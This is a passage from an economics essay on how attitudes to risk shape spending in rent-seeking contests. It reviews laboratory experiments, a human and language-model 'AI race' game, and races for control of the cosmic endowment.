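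Whether extra spending raises or lowers a contestant's risk depends on how likely it already is to win. A common measure of risk is the variance, which is p(1 − p)R² for a prize R and a chance p of winning. With a prize of 100, raising the chance from 10 to 11 per cent increases the variance from 900 to 979, while raising it from 80 to 81 per cent reduces the variance from 1,600 to 1,539. The variance peaks at 50 per cent, where a small change in the chance of winning hardly affects it.

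This can be turned into a formula for small prizes. A risk-averse contestant values a small gamble at roughly its average payoff minus a/2 times its variance:

pR − x − (a/2)·p(1 − p)R²

A slightly higher chance of winning is then worth 1 − (aR/2)(1 − 2p) times as much to it as to a risk-neutral contestant. In a Tullock contest with r = 1, each of n identical contestants wins with probability 1/n, so

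dissipation rate ≈ (1 − 1/n)·[1 − (aR/2)(1 − 2/n)]

The factor (1 − 1/n) is the risk-neutral rate, and the square bracket is the correction for risk aversion. With very many contestants the correction is 1 − aR/2, as before. The percentage reduction is four fifths as large with ten contestants and a third as large with three. With two there is no reduction, because each has an even chance of winning and a little more spending leaves the variance unchanged. For a small prize, a favourite with more than an even chance has a correction above 1, so its risk aversion is a reason to spend more.

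Cornes and Hartley credit Millner and Pratt (1991) with pointing out that risk aversion need not reduce spending in a contest between two identical players. Konrad and Schlesinger (1997) extended the point to any finite number of players. They split the effect of a higher outlay into one part that spreads the possible results further apart and another that draws them closer together, and showed that either can dominate. The effect is ambiguous only because the outlay changes the chance of winning. Spending that enlarges the prize without changing the chance of winning pays off only when the contestant wins, which is when they need the money least, so risk aversion always discourages it.

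### Prudence decides between two equals

For two identical contestants one can say exactly when risk aversion lowers the outlay. Let W be a contestant's wealth if it wins and L its wealth if it loses, both after paying its outlay x. When both spend x in a Tullock contest with r = 1, one more unit of outlay raises the chance of winning by 1/(4x), which is worth [u(W) − u(L)]/(4x). The unit is lost in either case, so it costs the average of u′(W) and u′(L). At the best outlay the gain equals the cost, and solving for x gives

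x = (R/4) · (average of u′ over all wealth levels from L to W) / (average of u′(L) and u′(W))

A risk-neutral contestant spends R/4. A risk-averse contestant spends R/4 multiplied by a ratio of two averages of u′, the marginal utility of money. The numerator is the average over the whole range from losing to winning, and the denominator is the average at the two ends. If u′ falls in a straight line, the two averages are equal and the contestant spends R/4 however risk-averse it is. If u′ falls steeply at first and then flattens out, the average at the ends is higher and the contestant spends less than R/4. This shape means that the utility function has a positive third derivative, which economists call prudence. An imprudent contestant, whose utility function has a negative third derivative, spends more than R/4.

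Sahm explains the result by saying that a prudent person minds a given gamble more when poor than when rich. Since the outlay is gone win or lose, a contestant who spends more faces the same gamble with less wealth. Economists first studied prudence to explain why people save more when their future income becomes less certain.

The table compares four kinds of contestant, each starting with a wealth of 100 and competing for a prize of 100 at r = 1. The three risk-averse kinds have the utility functions −e^(−z/150), z − z²/500 and z − z³/120,000, where z is wealth. At the starting wealth, these functions have the same coefficient of absolute risk aversion, 1/150, but different third derivatives.

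| Contestants | Total outlay, two contestants | Total outlay, limit with many |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| Risk-averse and prudent | 48.2 | 73.0 |
| Risk-averse, third derivative zero | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| Risk-averse and imprudent | 53.7 | 55.6 |

With two contestants, prudence lowers spending only from 50 to 48.2, whereas in a large contest the same people would spend 27 per cent less than risk-neutral ones. Two imprudent contestants spend more than a risk-neutral pair. With many contestants, the order of the three risk-averse kinds reverses, because each outlay is too small to make anyone noticeably poorer, and prudence only makes the later units of the prize lose value more slowly. In this example, a third contestant is enough to remove the overspending, as three imprudent contestants spend 59.5 in total, while three risk-neutral ones would spend 66.7.

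Millner and Pratt proved the result for two players, and their experiment was consistent with it. In 2010 Treich extended one half of it to any number of identical contestants and a wide class of rules for choosing the winner, showing that contestants who are both risk-averse and prudent spend less than risk-neutral ones. Cornes and Hartley extended this to unequal contestants at r = 1, provided that nobody has more than an even chance of winning, which excludes the favourites for whom spending reduces risk.

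Prudence is enough to put spending below the risk-neutral level, but Sahm needs a different condition to compare two groups that are both risk-averse. He writes the more risk-averse group's utility as a function φ of the other group's utility, and proves that two equal contestants from the more risk-averse group spend less than two from the other group if φ has a positive third derivative. He also finds that a contestant with quadratic utility, whose third derivative is zero, spends exactly as much as a risk-neutral rival and wins half the time. In a wide range of cases that satisfy his condition on φ, the more risk-averse of two rivals spends less and wins less often.

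Imprudence is probably rare. Anyone whose willingness to take a given gamble rises with wealth, or doesn't change with it, is prudent. The utility functions that economists usually assume, including the square root and the logarithm, all imply prudence. The overspending in the last row of the table is a valid counterexample to the claim that risk aversion always lowers outlays, but I don't expect it to be common.

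All these results assume that a contestant pays its outlay and learns the result at the same time. Menegatti (2020), in *Risk aversion in two-period rent-seeking games*, objects that research, lobbying and training usually come well before the award. In his model the contestant pays out of its wealth in one period and may receive the prize in the next. Its best outlay then satisfies

u′(w₀ − x) = δ·p′·[u(w₁ + R) − u(w₁)]

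where w₀ and w₁ are its wealth in the two periods, p′ is the increase in its chance of winning from one more unit of outlay, and δ is at most 1 and measures how much it cares about the later period. Risk aversion now lowers the outlay without any help from prudence, given a restriction on the contestants' wealth. It is enough, for example, that a contestant has no more left after paying than it will have later if it loses. Money is then at least as valuable to it when it pays as when it might win. If the imprudent pair in the table had 100 in each period and valued both periods equally, each would spend 12.9 instead of 26.9.

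Part of this reduction comes from the wish to spread consumption evenly over time, which has little to do with risk. In Menegatti's model, as he acknowledges, the same curvature of the utility function produces both this wish and risk aversion. An early outlay for a late prize makes consumption less even. A contestant spends more if it is richer in the first period and less if it expects to be richer in the second. Even a risk-neutral contestant spends less if it discounts the future heavily.

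Menegatti also reports a 2018 finding by Liu and colleagues that risk aversion raises contestants' offers if only the winner has to pay. A higher offer then costs contestants nothing if they lose, and it makes losing less likely. The usual conclusion that risk aversion lowers outlays therefore depends on losers paying too.

### Contestants who like risk

Some contestants may be risk lovers, who prefer a gamble to its average payoff. Jindapon and Whaley (2015), in *Risk lovers and the rent over-investment puzzle*, prove that a Tullock contest has exactly one equilibrium for a class of risk lovers, who may differ from one another. They also find that imprudent risk lovers spend more than risk-neutral contestants, and that a large number of risk lovers can dissipate the whole prize.

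Contestants who are both risk-loving and prudent can spend more or less in total than risk-neutral ones. Suppose each contestant has a wealth of 400, the prize is 100 and utility is the cube of wealth, which implies both traits. Two contestants then spend 49.5 in total, slightly less than a risk-neutral pair. Six spend 97, compared with 83 for six risk-neutral contestants, and the limiting formula gives 127 for a very large number.

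Spending of 127 on a prize of 100 is consistent with the ceiling that Baye, Kovenock and de Vries proved, because their proof assumes risk-neutral contestants. A risk lover can also avoid any loss by staying out, but it accepts a loss on average for the chance of a large gain, as people do when they buy lottery tickets. Such overspending can occur without miscalculation, but it requires contestants whose marginal utility rises with wealth over the whole range of the gamble, which is a strong assumption when the outlay is a large part of what they own.

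### The cost of bearing the risk

Lower outlays do not necessarily leave risk-averse contestants better off. Allard (1999), in *Risk Aversion and the Full-Costs of Rent-Seeking*, argues that earlier analyses counted what contestants spend but ignored the welfare they lose by bearing risk. When he includes that loss, risk aversion substantially increases the total loss, except in contests that combine very strong risk aversion with strong asymmetry.

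The prudent pair from the table illustrates his argument. Each values an even chance of 100 at a sure 41.8 and spends 24.1, so taking part is worth 41.8 − 24.1 = 17.7 to each and 35.4 to both. They therefore lose 64.6 of the 100 the prize was worth, 48.2 through outlays and 16.4 through the burden of risk. A risk-neutral pair would have spent 50 in total and kept the other 50. Risk aversion reduces the outlay by 1.8 but increases the full cost, including risk, by 14.6.

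In a very large contest, the full cost equals the entire prize. Contestants keep raising their outlays until taking part is worth almost nothing to them, so they lose through risk whatever part of the prize they do not spend. With many of the prudent contestants and a prize of 100, outlays account for 73 and risk for 27. An all-pay auction has the same full cost even with only two contestants. Hillman and Samet found that risk aversion lowers total spending in such auctions, and with two of the prudent contestants the average total is 89 instead of 100. Each is still indifferent between competing and staying out, so the remaining 11 is the loss from risk. Posner's claim that competition uses up the whole rent holds in these cases if one counts contestants' wellbeing, but not if one counts only resources.

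Whether to count the cost of risk depends on what would happen without the contest. If an official would otherwise award the licence by tossing a coin, the two contestants would still bear a risk that costs them 16.4, so the contest would add only the outlays. If the prize would otherwise be divided equally, each would have a sure 50, and the contest would cause the full loss of 64.6. It also matters who bears the risk, since an investor with equal shares in both firms receives the same amount whichever wins and loses only the 48.2 that the firms spend. Allard is right that outlays do not fully measure the harm to risk-averse people, but the dissipation rate remains the right measure of the lawyers, chips or working hours that a contest uses up.

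### The least cautious contestants set the total

The limiting formula assumes that all contestants have the same attitude to risk. One might expect a mixed group to spend an average of what its members would spend among their own kind. Cornes and Hartley (2000), in *Rentseeking by Players with Constant Absolute Risk Aversion*, show that this is wrong for large contests with r = 1. They assume that each contestant's coefficient a stays the same at all levels of wealth, but differs between contestants. The dropout value, as a share of the prize, is then

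(1 − e^(−aR)) / (aR)

For a prize of 100, a cautious contestant with a = 0.01 drops out when the others spend 63.2 or more. A bold one with a = 0.001 stays in until they spend 95.2. Two bold contestants on their own spend 50.0 in total, which is low enough for cautious ones to join. Three bold contestants spend 65.5, which is above the cautious contestants' dropout value, so none of them take part, even if there are thousands. As more bold contestants arrive, the total rises towards 95.2. The population's average attitude to risk does not affect this total.

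Cornes and Hartley then let contestants differ in their attitudes to risk. If their coefficients of risk aversion are drawn at random from a distribution, the dissipation rate in a large contest approaches the rate for the lowest coefficient that the distribution allows. If the distribution allows coefficients arbitrarily close to zero, contestants dissipate the entire prize in the limit, even though all of them are risk-averse. Hillman and Katz's result for identical contestants can therefore be seriously misleading about a large and varied group. Outside observers will also see only the contestants who stayed in, and may underestimate how cautious the others are.

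This holds only if enough contestants have little or no risk aversion. Suppose two contestants are risk-neutral and everyone else has a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.016. The two risk-neutral contestants spend 50 between them, which is above the others' dropout value of 49.9, so the others stay out and half the prize is not dissipated.

Selection also weakens when r is below 1. The first small outlay then buys a disproportionately large chance of winning, so every contestant spends something, however cautious. With many identical contestants, the dissipation rate is r times the rate at r = 1. In a mixed group, the cautious members lower the total. For example, at r = 0.5 and with a prize of 100, a large group spends 50 if everyone is risk-neutral, 31.6 if everyone has a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01, and 42.9 if the group is split equally between the two types.

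Even identical contestants can divide into those who compete and those who stay out. In the later paper, Cornes and Hartley give an example with ten contestants at r = 1 who have the same quadratic utility function. If the prize is 100, there is an equilibrium in which each spends 5.63, or 56.3 in total. There are also equilibria in which any three spend 18.4 each and the other seven spend nothing. The three then spend 55.2 in total, just above the dropout value of 55, so nobody else wants to join, and each of the three is better off than when all ten compete.

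The quadratic function causes this because it makes people more risk-averse as they become richer. Cornes and Hartley conjectured that there is only one equilibrium when absolute risk aversion stays constant or falls with wealth, and Sahm reports that Yamazaki proved this in 2009. So if contestants have ordinary attitudes to risk, those with the lower dropout values are the ones who drop out of a contest at r = 1.

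## What experiments show

The predictions so far assume that contestants calculate correctly and care only about their own money. Economists have tested both assumptions by paying people to play Tullock contests, and most players spend more than the theory predicts.

Millner and Pratt ran the first such experiment in 1989. They put people in pairs, changed the pairs from round to round and let each pair compete for $8. With r = 1, where each person's chance of winning equals their share of the pair's spending, theory predicts that each will spend $2. Baye and colleagues report that people spent $2.24 on average, so a pair dissipated 56 per cent of the prize instead of the predicted 50.

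Millner and Pratt also ran the contest with r = 3. They predicted that each player would spend $6, based on the first-order condition, which fails above r = 2. Players spent $3.34 on average, about a sixth less than the true equilibrium average of close to $4. Neither version was a clean test, because players could add to their outlays over a short interval, while in the theory they commit simultaneously.

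Later experiments mostly found larger gaps. Sheremeta's *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (2013) reviewed 30 experiments with r = 1 and equal contestants. In 28 of them, people spent significantly more than predicted, by 10 to 256 per cent. The median excess across all 30 was 72 per cent, and in several experiments the average player lost money.

The median is a poor guide to small contests. In an experiment by Lim and colleagues that Sheremeta describes, people overspent by 30 per cent with two contestants, 61 per cent with four and 230 per cent with nine. These figures imply dissipation rates of 65, 121 and 293 per cent, compared with predictions of 50, 75 and 89. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) revisits the 30 experiments and also finds that overspending rises with the number of contestants, and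 that it first rises and then falls as players' budgets grow relative to the prize. Sheremeta's regression implies overspending of about 22 per cent for two contestants whose budgets equal the prize. For a race between two matched rivals, 20 to 30 per cent is therefore a more sensible starting point than the median of 72 per cent.

### Why people overspend

Some of the excess spending comes from mistakes. A player who doesn't understand the game may pick any amount between zero and the whole budget, and if the budget is large, such guesses average more than the predicted outlay. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four competing for a prize of 120, where the predicted outlay is 22.5 each. He gave some players a budget of 60 and others 40. Neither limit should matter to someone who wants to spend 22.5, but pure guessing would average 30 with the larger budget and 20 with the smaller. The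 players spent 29.3 and 21.0 on average, close to what guessing would produce. However, players with the larger budget were also richer, which alone may have led them to spend more.

Mistakes in this game reduce expected profit only slightly. If three contestants spend 22.5 each, the fourth expects a profit of 7.5 from doing the same and 3 from spending twice as much. The difference is less than 4 per cent of the prize, so a player who sees only wins and losses will take many rounds to notice it. Shogren and Baik (1991), in *Reexamining Efficient Rent-Seeking in Laboratory Markets*, gave players a table of expected payoffs, and outlays matched the theory. Sheremeta attributes this result to a budget limit of 24 for a prize of 32, but the limit can't be the whole explanation. Random guesses between 0 and 24 would average 12, and theory predicts 8, so the table probably helped.

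A second explanation is that people enjoy winning. After 30 rounds of the contest for 120, Sheremeta asked players to compete once more for a prize of zero. More than 40 per cent of them spent money on it, and these players tended to have spent more in the earlier rounds. Some may have thought the experimenter expected them to spend, and others may have been confused. If players value winning itself, that value adds to the prize. Someone who overspends by 72 per cent for this reason alone must value winning at 72 per cent of the prize money.

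Players may also care about beating the others. In an experiment that Sheremeta also reviews, Mago and colleagues estimated that 67 per cent of players wanted to earn more than their rivals and that 51 per cent valued winning in itself. Contestants who care only about how far their earnings exceed the others' average dissipate the whole prize at r = 1, regardless of their number.

The number of contestants helps distinguish between these explanations. The table compares the overspending that Lim and colleagues observed with what two of the motives would produce on their own.

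| Contestants | Observed | Pure guessing, budget equal to the prize | Maximising the lead over rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 61% | 167% | 33% |
| 9 | 230% | 406% | 13% |

Overspending rose with the number of contestants. Concern for relative payoffs predicts that it would fall, and a fixed joy of winning predicts the same percentage at every contest size. Only guessing predicts the rise, so mistakes are probably the main reason for the extreme waste in large laboratory contests. The three explanations can't be told apart in the data from contests with two people. People also tend to overrate small chances, which would raise spending in large contests and lower it in small ones.

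Wrong guesses about a rival's spending can't explain why contestants overspend in two-person contests. For a prize of 100 at r = 1, the best reply to any amount the rival spends is at most 25, the equilibrium amount.

### Cautious players

More risk-averse people spend less in these contests. *Loss Aversion and Rent-Seeking* (Kong, 2008) reports that in Millner and Pratt's 1991 experiment, the more risk-averse players spent about as much as the theory predicts for risk-neutral ones, and the less risk-averse players spent more. Risk aversion thus roughly offset the general tendency to overspend. Sheremeta lists four later experiments in which risk-averse players also spent less than others.

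Measured risk aversion has a surprisingly large effect for such small prizes. In theory, risk aversion hardly matters when the prize is tiny relative to a contestant's wealth, so it should have no visible effect when the prize is a few dollars. Either people judge each gamble without regard to the rest of their wealth, or the tests of risk aversion partly measure something else.

Loss aversion is one candidate. A loss-averse person minds losing a pound more than they enjoy gaining one, and this affects small gambles as much as large ones. Cornes and Hartley built it into the Tullock contest by multiplying every loss by a factor λ (lambda), which is 1 for someone who weighs losses and gains equally. For n identical contestants, a prize R and r = 1, total spending is then

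n(n − 1)R / [n² + (λ − 1)(n − 1)²]

A higher λ makes the denominator larger and spending lower.

Kong tested this prediction at the University of Nottingham. She first asked students how much money they would accept for a mug, a notebook and a box of chocolates, and how much they would pay for each. She used the ratio of the two prices to estimate λ. She dropped 13 students whose answers were inconsistent and divided the other 60 into a more loss-averse half, with an average ratio of 1.52, and a less loss-averse half, with an average of 1.03. Two days later the students played 30 rounds in fixed groups of three from the same half. In each round every player had 300 tokens and competed for a prize of 200 tokens, worth 20 pence.

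| Average total outlay per group | More loss-averse | Less loss-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the formula | 108 | 132 |
| Rounds 1–10 | 179 | 242 |
| Rounds 11–20 | 152 | 181 |
| Rounds 21–30 | 181 | 202 |

In the first ten rounds, the less loss-averse groups spent 35 per cent more than the more loss-averse groups, and nine of those ten less loss-averse groups spent more than the prize was worth. The gap later narrowed and was no longer statistically significant. Both kinds of group spent far more than predicted throughout.

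With practice, the students' spending drifted towards full dissipation rather than the equilibrium. Groups that had spent more than 200 tended to cut back, and groups that had spent less tended to spend more. Kong suggests that players may have copied whoever did best. The winner of a round earns the most and has usually bought the most tickets, so imitation pushes spending up until the group as a whole starts to lose money.

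### People in an AI race

Players in a Tullock contest spend money to compete. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people could compete by taking risks instead. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. Pairs of players acted as companies developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points.

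Players also earned a small number of points each round. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. At the end of the race, a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned, but the loser faced no such risk. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

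Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 each if the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 27 if it is 60 and 7 if it is 90. At 90 per cent, the pair loses almost nine tenths of what it could have had. Yet a player who always chooses Safe against one who always chooses Unsafe can expect only 5.4, so even at that risk, unconditional restraint by one side leaves that player worse off than choosing Unsafe too.

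From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60 and 56.4 per cent when it was 90. The researchers had announced in advance that they would compare the two higher levels, and found no difference. They added the 10 per cent version later. Its share of unsafe choices was about 8 percentage points higher than at the other two levels, a statistically significant but modest difference.

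Players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, did not predict their choices in the race, unlike in the lottery contests. This may be because a cautious player has reasons both to choose Unsafe and to avoid it. Choosing Unsafe makes losing the race less likely but exposes a winner to a setback.

The rival's last move mattered more. In a regression that also included the player's own last move and its position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had done so. The evidence that players took more risks when behind, the finding that gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about 34 per cent higher odds of choosing Unsafe, but this estimate is barely significant, and it is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move.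 Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, and they caution against interpreting them as causal.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the two-player race and compared seven of them with the 340 people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

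The next table gives the share of unsafe choices at each maximum risk, to the nearest per cent, for the five models with published figures. The human figures exclude the first round. The top row comes from an evolutionary model in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
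| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk grew, while the two GPT models hardly reacted. Claude Opus 5 came closest to a sharp switch, making almost only unsafe choices at the lowest risk and almost none at the highest.

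Each model also played in a narrower range of ways than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the games by eleven recurring patterns of moves. People produced all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 game fell into one of just two. GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average almost exactly, but over half of its games fit none of the eleven.

Instructions affected the models' choices far more than risk attitudes affected people's. Giving a model a risk-seeking persona instead of a cautious one raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The persona also changed the effect of position. In races with three to five players and no persona, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it led, but with risk-seeking personas the leaders took more risks.

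The language models that play the game probably do not all follow it. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. The researchers didn't report this check for the seven models in the comparison. Their results describe how particular models respond to particular prompts, and are weak evidence about what a company or government advised by AI would do.

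### What carries over to firms and states

Large organisations have more reason than students to avoid simple mistakes. Doubling one's spending in the four-player contest costs less than a penny when the prize is 20 pence. The same error over a prize of $100 billion costs nearly $4 billion, far more than advice on how to avoid it. But experimenters tell their players what the prize is worth and how spending affects the chance of winning, and nobody can tell an AI company either of these things. Advisers can therefore correct a company's arithmetic and still leave errors of judgement, such as overconfidence. *Overconfidence in Tullock contests* finds that overconfidence also draws in more contestants, which raises total spending further.

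The joy of winning should matter less as prizes grow, unless the pleasure grows with them. A thrill worth 10 pence raises the value of a 20 pence prize by half, but adds almost nothing to the value of a market worth billions. National prestige may not lose importance as the stakes grow. Of the three motives, concern for relative position is the most likely to carry over to states, which often measure their security against a rival's strength. This concern could raise dissipation from 50 to 100 per cent in a contest between two equal rivals with r = 1.

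Ordinary experiments omit the threat of failure that disciplines firms. In *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests*, Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026) had groups of four compete for a prize of 100 and occasionally replaced one player with a newcomer. The player replaced was the last round's lowest earner in some groups and was chosen at random in others. Theory predicts that players will spend 18.75 each if they maximise profit and 25 if they maximise their chance of staying. Players spent close to 25 when the lowest earner had to leave and more when the choice was random. The threat of elimination therefore reduced waste, but groups still spent about the whole prize. The result may not hold when one contestant takes everything, because these players divided the prize in proportion to their spending. States also seldom face this kind of elimination.

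Other departures lower dissipation. Small budgets do so by limiting what players can spend, and the only two experiments in Sheremeta's sample without significant overspending had budgets well below the prize. People also spend less when they have earned their budget than when the experimenter gives it to them, which suggests that managers who spend investors' money or officials who spend taxes may be less restrained. In *Efficient rent-seeking in experiment*, Vogt, Weimann and Yang (2002) found that players in open-ended contests learned to reach the efficient outcome, in which they waste little or nothing. AI companies that compete through successive model releases might learn similar restraint.

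A contest for a lasting decisive advantage gives contestants no chance to practise, because it ends when somebody wins. The first ten rounds of Kong's experiment may therefore be a better guide than the last ten. Loss aversion made the most difference in those early rounds, but the less loss-averse groups also spent 121 per cent of the prize.

In the AI race experiment, unlike in a real race, a setback affected only the winner who had taken the risks, and a player could avoid it by losing. People who accepted a 90 per cent maximum risk of losing £2 might behave quite differently if the loss were permanent and fell on everyone. Players' tendency to take risks when a rival did is more likely to carry over to a real race, because it resembles copying a rival's last move, which is common in other repeated games. One contestant's decision to cut corners would then increase the danger by much more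 than that contestant's own risk, because rivals would cut corners too.

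## What happens when the prize is the cosmic endowment

When a prize equals each contestant's wealth, a large crowd of contestants with logarithmic utility spends a total of 69 per cent of the prize's value. The cosmic endowment is far larger than any contestant's wealth. It contains about 2 × 10^21 stars, the number that our radio signals will ever pass according to *A Map of the Universe*. A contestant that already owned the whole solar system would hold only one of them. Risk-averse contestants would spend only a tiny fraction of the endowment's value, but that could still be most of what they own.

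### Outlay grows much more slowly than the prize

Let W be a contestant's present wealth and R the prize, both measured in units of resources. As the number of identical contestants in a Tullock contest with r = 1 grows, total outlay approaches Cornes and Hartley's dropout value, [u(W + R) − u(W)] / u′(W). This equals W·ln(1 + R/W) if utility u is the logarithm of wealth, and W·R/(W + R) if it is minus 1/wealth.

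The next table applies the formula to increasingly large prizes. It gives the contestants' total outlay as a multiple of one contestant's wealth, with the dissipation rate in brackets. The figures in this table and the one after it are original calculations, not results that Cornes and Hartley published.

| Prize (R/W) | Risk-neutral | Square root of wealth | Logarithm of wealth | Minus 1/wealth |
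|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (100%) | 0.83 (83%) | 0.69 (69%) | 0.50 (50%) |
| 10 | 10 (100%) | 4.6 (46%) | 2.4 (24%) | 0.91 (9.1%) |
| 100 | 100 (100%) | 18 (18%) | 4.6 (4.6%) | 0.99 (1.0%) |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 (100%) | 1,998 (0.2%) | 13.8 (0.0014%) | 1.00 (0.0001%) |

If each contestant has wealth W and logarithmic utility, making a large prize ten times larger adds only about 2.3 W to the total outlay. If utility is instead minus 1/wealth, the contestants together never spend more than W, however many there are and however large the prize. This utility function has a ceiling of zero, so winning can raise a contestant's utility by at most 1/W. A unit of money is worth 1/W² in utility, so even an infinite prize is worth only W units of money. Any utility function with a ceiling limits total outlay in the same way.

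### Nobody can stake more than they have

The risk-neutral column holds only if there are an enormous number of contestants. If two risk-neutral contestants, each with wealth W, compete for a prize worth a million times W, each should spend 250,000 W under Tullock's formula. Each has only W, so each stakes all of it. The formula's spending per contestant falls as more contestants enter, but it comes within W only when there are about a million of them.

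Ten risk-neutral contestants who each stake their entire wealth W use up 10 W in total, or 0.001 per cent of the prize. A very large crowd with logarithmic utility uses up 0.0014 per cent, although each member risks almost nothing. Because the dissipation rates are so similar, the share of their own wealth that contestants use up is a more informative measure for a prize this large.

A contestant may stake far more than it started with, since a company can raise money from investors and a state can tax its citizens. But all the contestants together can use only the resources that exist before the race ends. If they used up the entire solar system, they would lose one of the endowment's 2 × 10^21 stars. That loss would be negligible to someone who cared only about the total, even though everyone now alive would lose everything.

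### Two rivals stake more than members of a crowd

When a contest has very many contestants, each outlay is so small that losing leaves a contestant about as rich as before. With only two, each has to consider how much wealth it will have left if it loses. The next table gives the share of its wealth that each of two identical rivals spends, again at r = 1.

| Prize (R/W) | Risk-neutral | Square root of wealth | Logarithm of wealth | Minus 1/wealth |
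|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 24% | 22% | 19% |
| 10 | 100% | 88% | 61% | 32% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 75% | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | over 99.9% | 89% | 33% |

A rival with logarithmic utility stakes 89 per cent of its wealth on the largest prize in the table. Losing would lower its utility by 2.2 units, while winning would raise it by 13.8. A rival with utility of minus 1/wealth stakes only a third of its wealth, because its utility can never rise above zero, while each further loss of wealth lowers its utility by more.

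These shares fall quickly as more contestants join. With ten contestants, each logarithmic contestant stakes 60 per cent and each of the other kind stakes 9 per cent. With a hundred, the shares are 12 per cent and 1 per cent respectively. The total staked still rises, from 1.8 W with two logarithmic contestants to 12.2 W with a hundred.

Beyond a certain point, the size of the prize hardly affects how much rivals stake. If it were 2 × 10^21 times each rival's wealth instead of a million times, the logarithmic rivals would stake 96 per cent instead of 89, and the others would still stake a third. The shape of the utility function matters far more, and nobody knows it over such a range. Economists estimate attitudes to risk from insurance, investments and small laboratory gambles, but someone who chooses a pension as if their utility were logarithmic may not treat a prize this large the same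 way.

Rivals may also have different utility functions. Suppose two rivals are equally wealthy, one is risk-neutral, the other has utility of minus 1/wealth, and the prize is a million times what each owns. In equilibrium, the risk-neutral rival stakes nearly everything, which is almost exactly enough to make the cautious rival drop out. The cautious rival therefore stakes only about a millionth of its wealth and wins about one race in a million. If it had logarithmic utility instead, it would stake 88 per cent of its wealth and win 47 per cent of the time. Two-sided races for enormous prizes can therefore strongly favour the rival whose utility from the prize is closest to proportional to its size.

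All these figures assume that the loser keeps what it didn't spend and that the loser's share is zero.

### Tomasik's race for the light cone

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes a race between deep ecologists and animal welfarists to control artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability in every domain. The deep ecologists want to preserve Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the suffering of wild animals. The animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if most wildlife habitats disappear. Whichever side gains control first takes the future light cone, which is everything that a signal sent from Earth could still reach.

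Suppose welfarists and ecologists each have an even chance of winning, and each values victory at 100 and defeat at 0. Each then has an expected payoff of 50. Tomasik suggests a compromise in which the welfarists eliminate 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, beginning with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They also preserve some copies of everything and replace some animals with robots or simulations that don't suffer. If each faction values this compromise at 60, both get a sure 60 instead of an expected 50. Both gain even if the race itself would have used none of their resources.

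The gain comes from diminishing returns. Each faction can satisfy its most important concerns first, so it values the first half of the control it wants more than the second half. Tomasik's factions are in effect risk-averse about control of the future, even if neither dislikes risk itself.

Two factions with linear values and incompatible aims, by contrast, each value half the endowment the same as an even chance of all of it, so dividing it saves them only what they would have spent on the race. If the endowment is worth a million times each faction's wealth, W, each expects 500,000 W either way and saves at most W by agreeing. The savings alone give them almost no reason to prefer an agreement to a race.

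Some agents would prefer the race to a settlement. Tomasik imagines one that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. With all the matter M in the light cone, it could build a brain worth M², so an even chance of getting everything is worth M²/2 to it. A guaranteed half would be worth only M²/4. It would settle only if guaranteed more than about 71 per cent, so two such agents with even chances could never agree on a division.

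He thinks that agents with increasing returns are rare, but physics could make them more common. The entropy that a black hole can absorb grows with the square of its mass, so a civilisation that used black holes to dispose of waste heat might more than double its computing by doubling its matter. Someone who valued computation linearly would then value matter more than linearly. This is speculative, and it matters only if other limits on computing don't bind first.

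### Who would have linear values

Total utilitarians are the standard example. They judge an outcome by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so if one star can support ten billion happy lives, two stars can support twice as many and are twice as good. The same reasoning applies to anyone who thinks some good, such as knowledge or beauty, is worth as much in the billionth galaxy as in the first. However, a contestant that discounts the distant future will care little about galaxies that take billions of years to reach.

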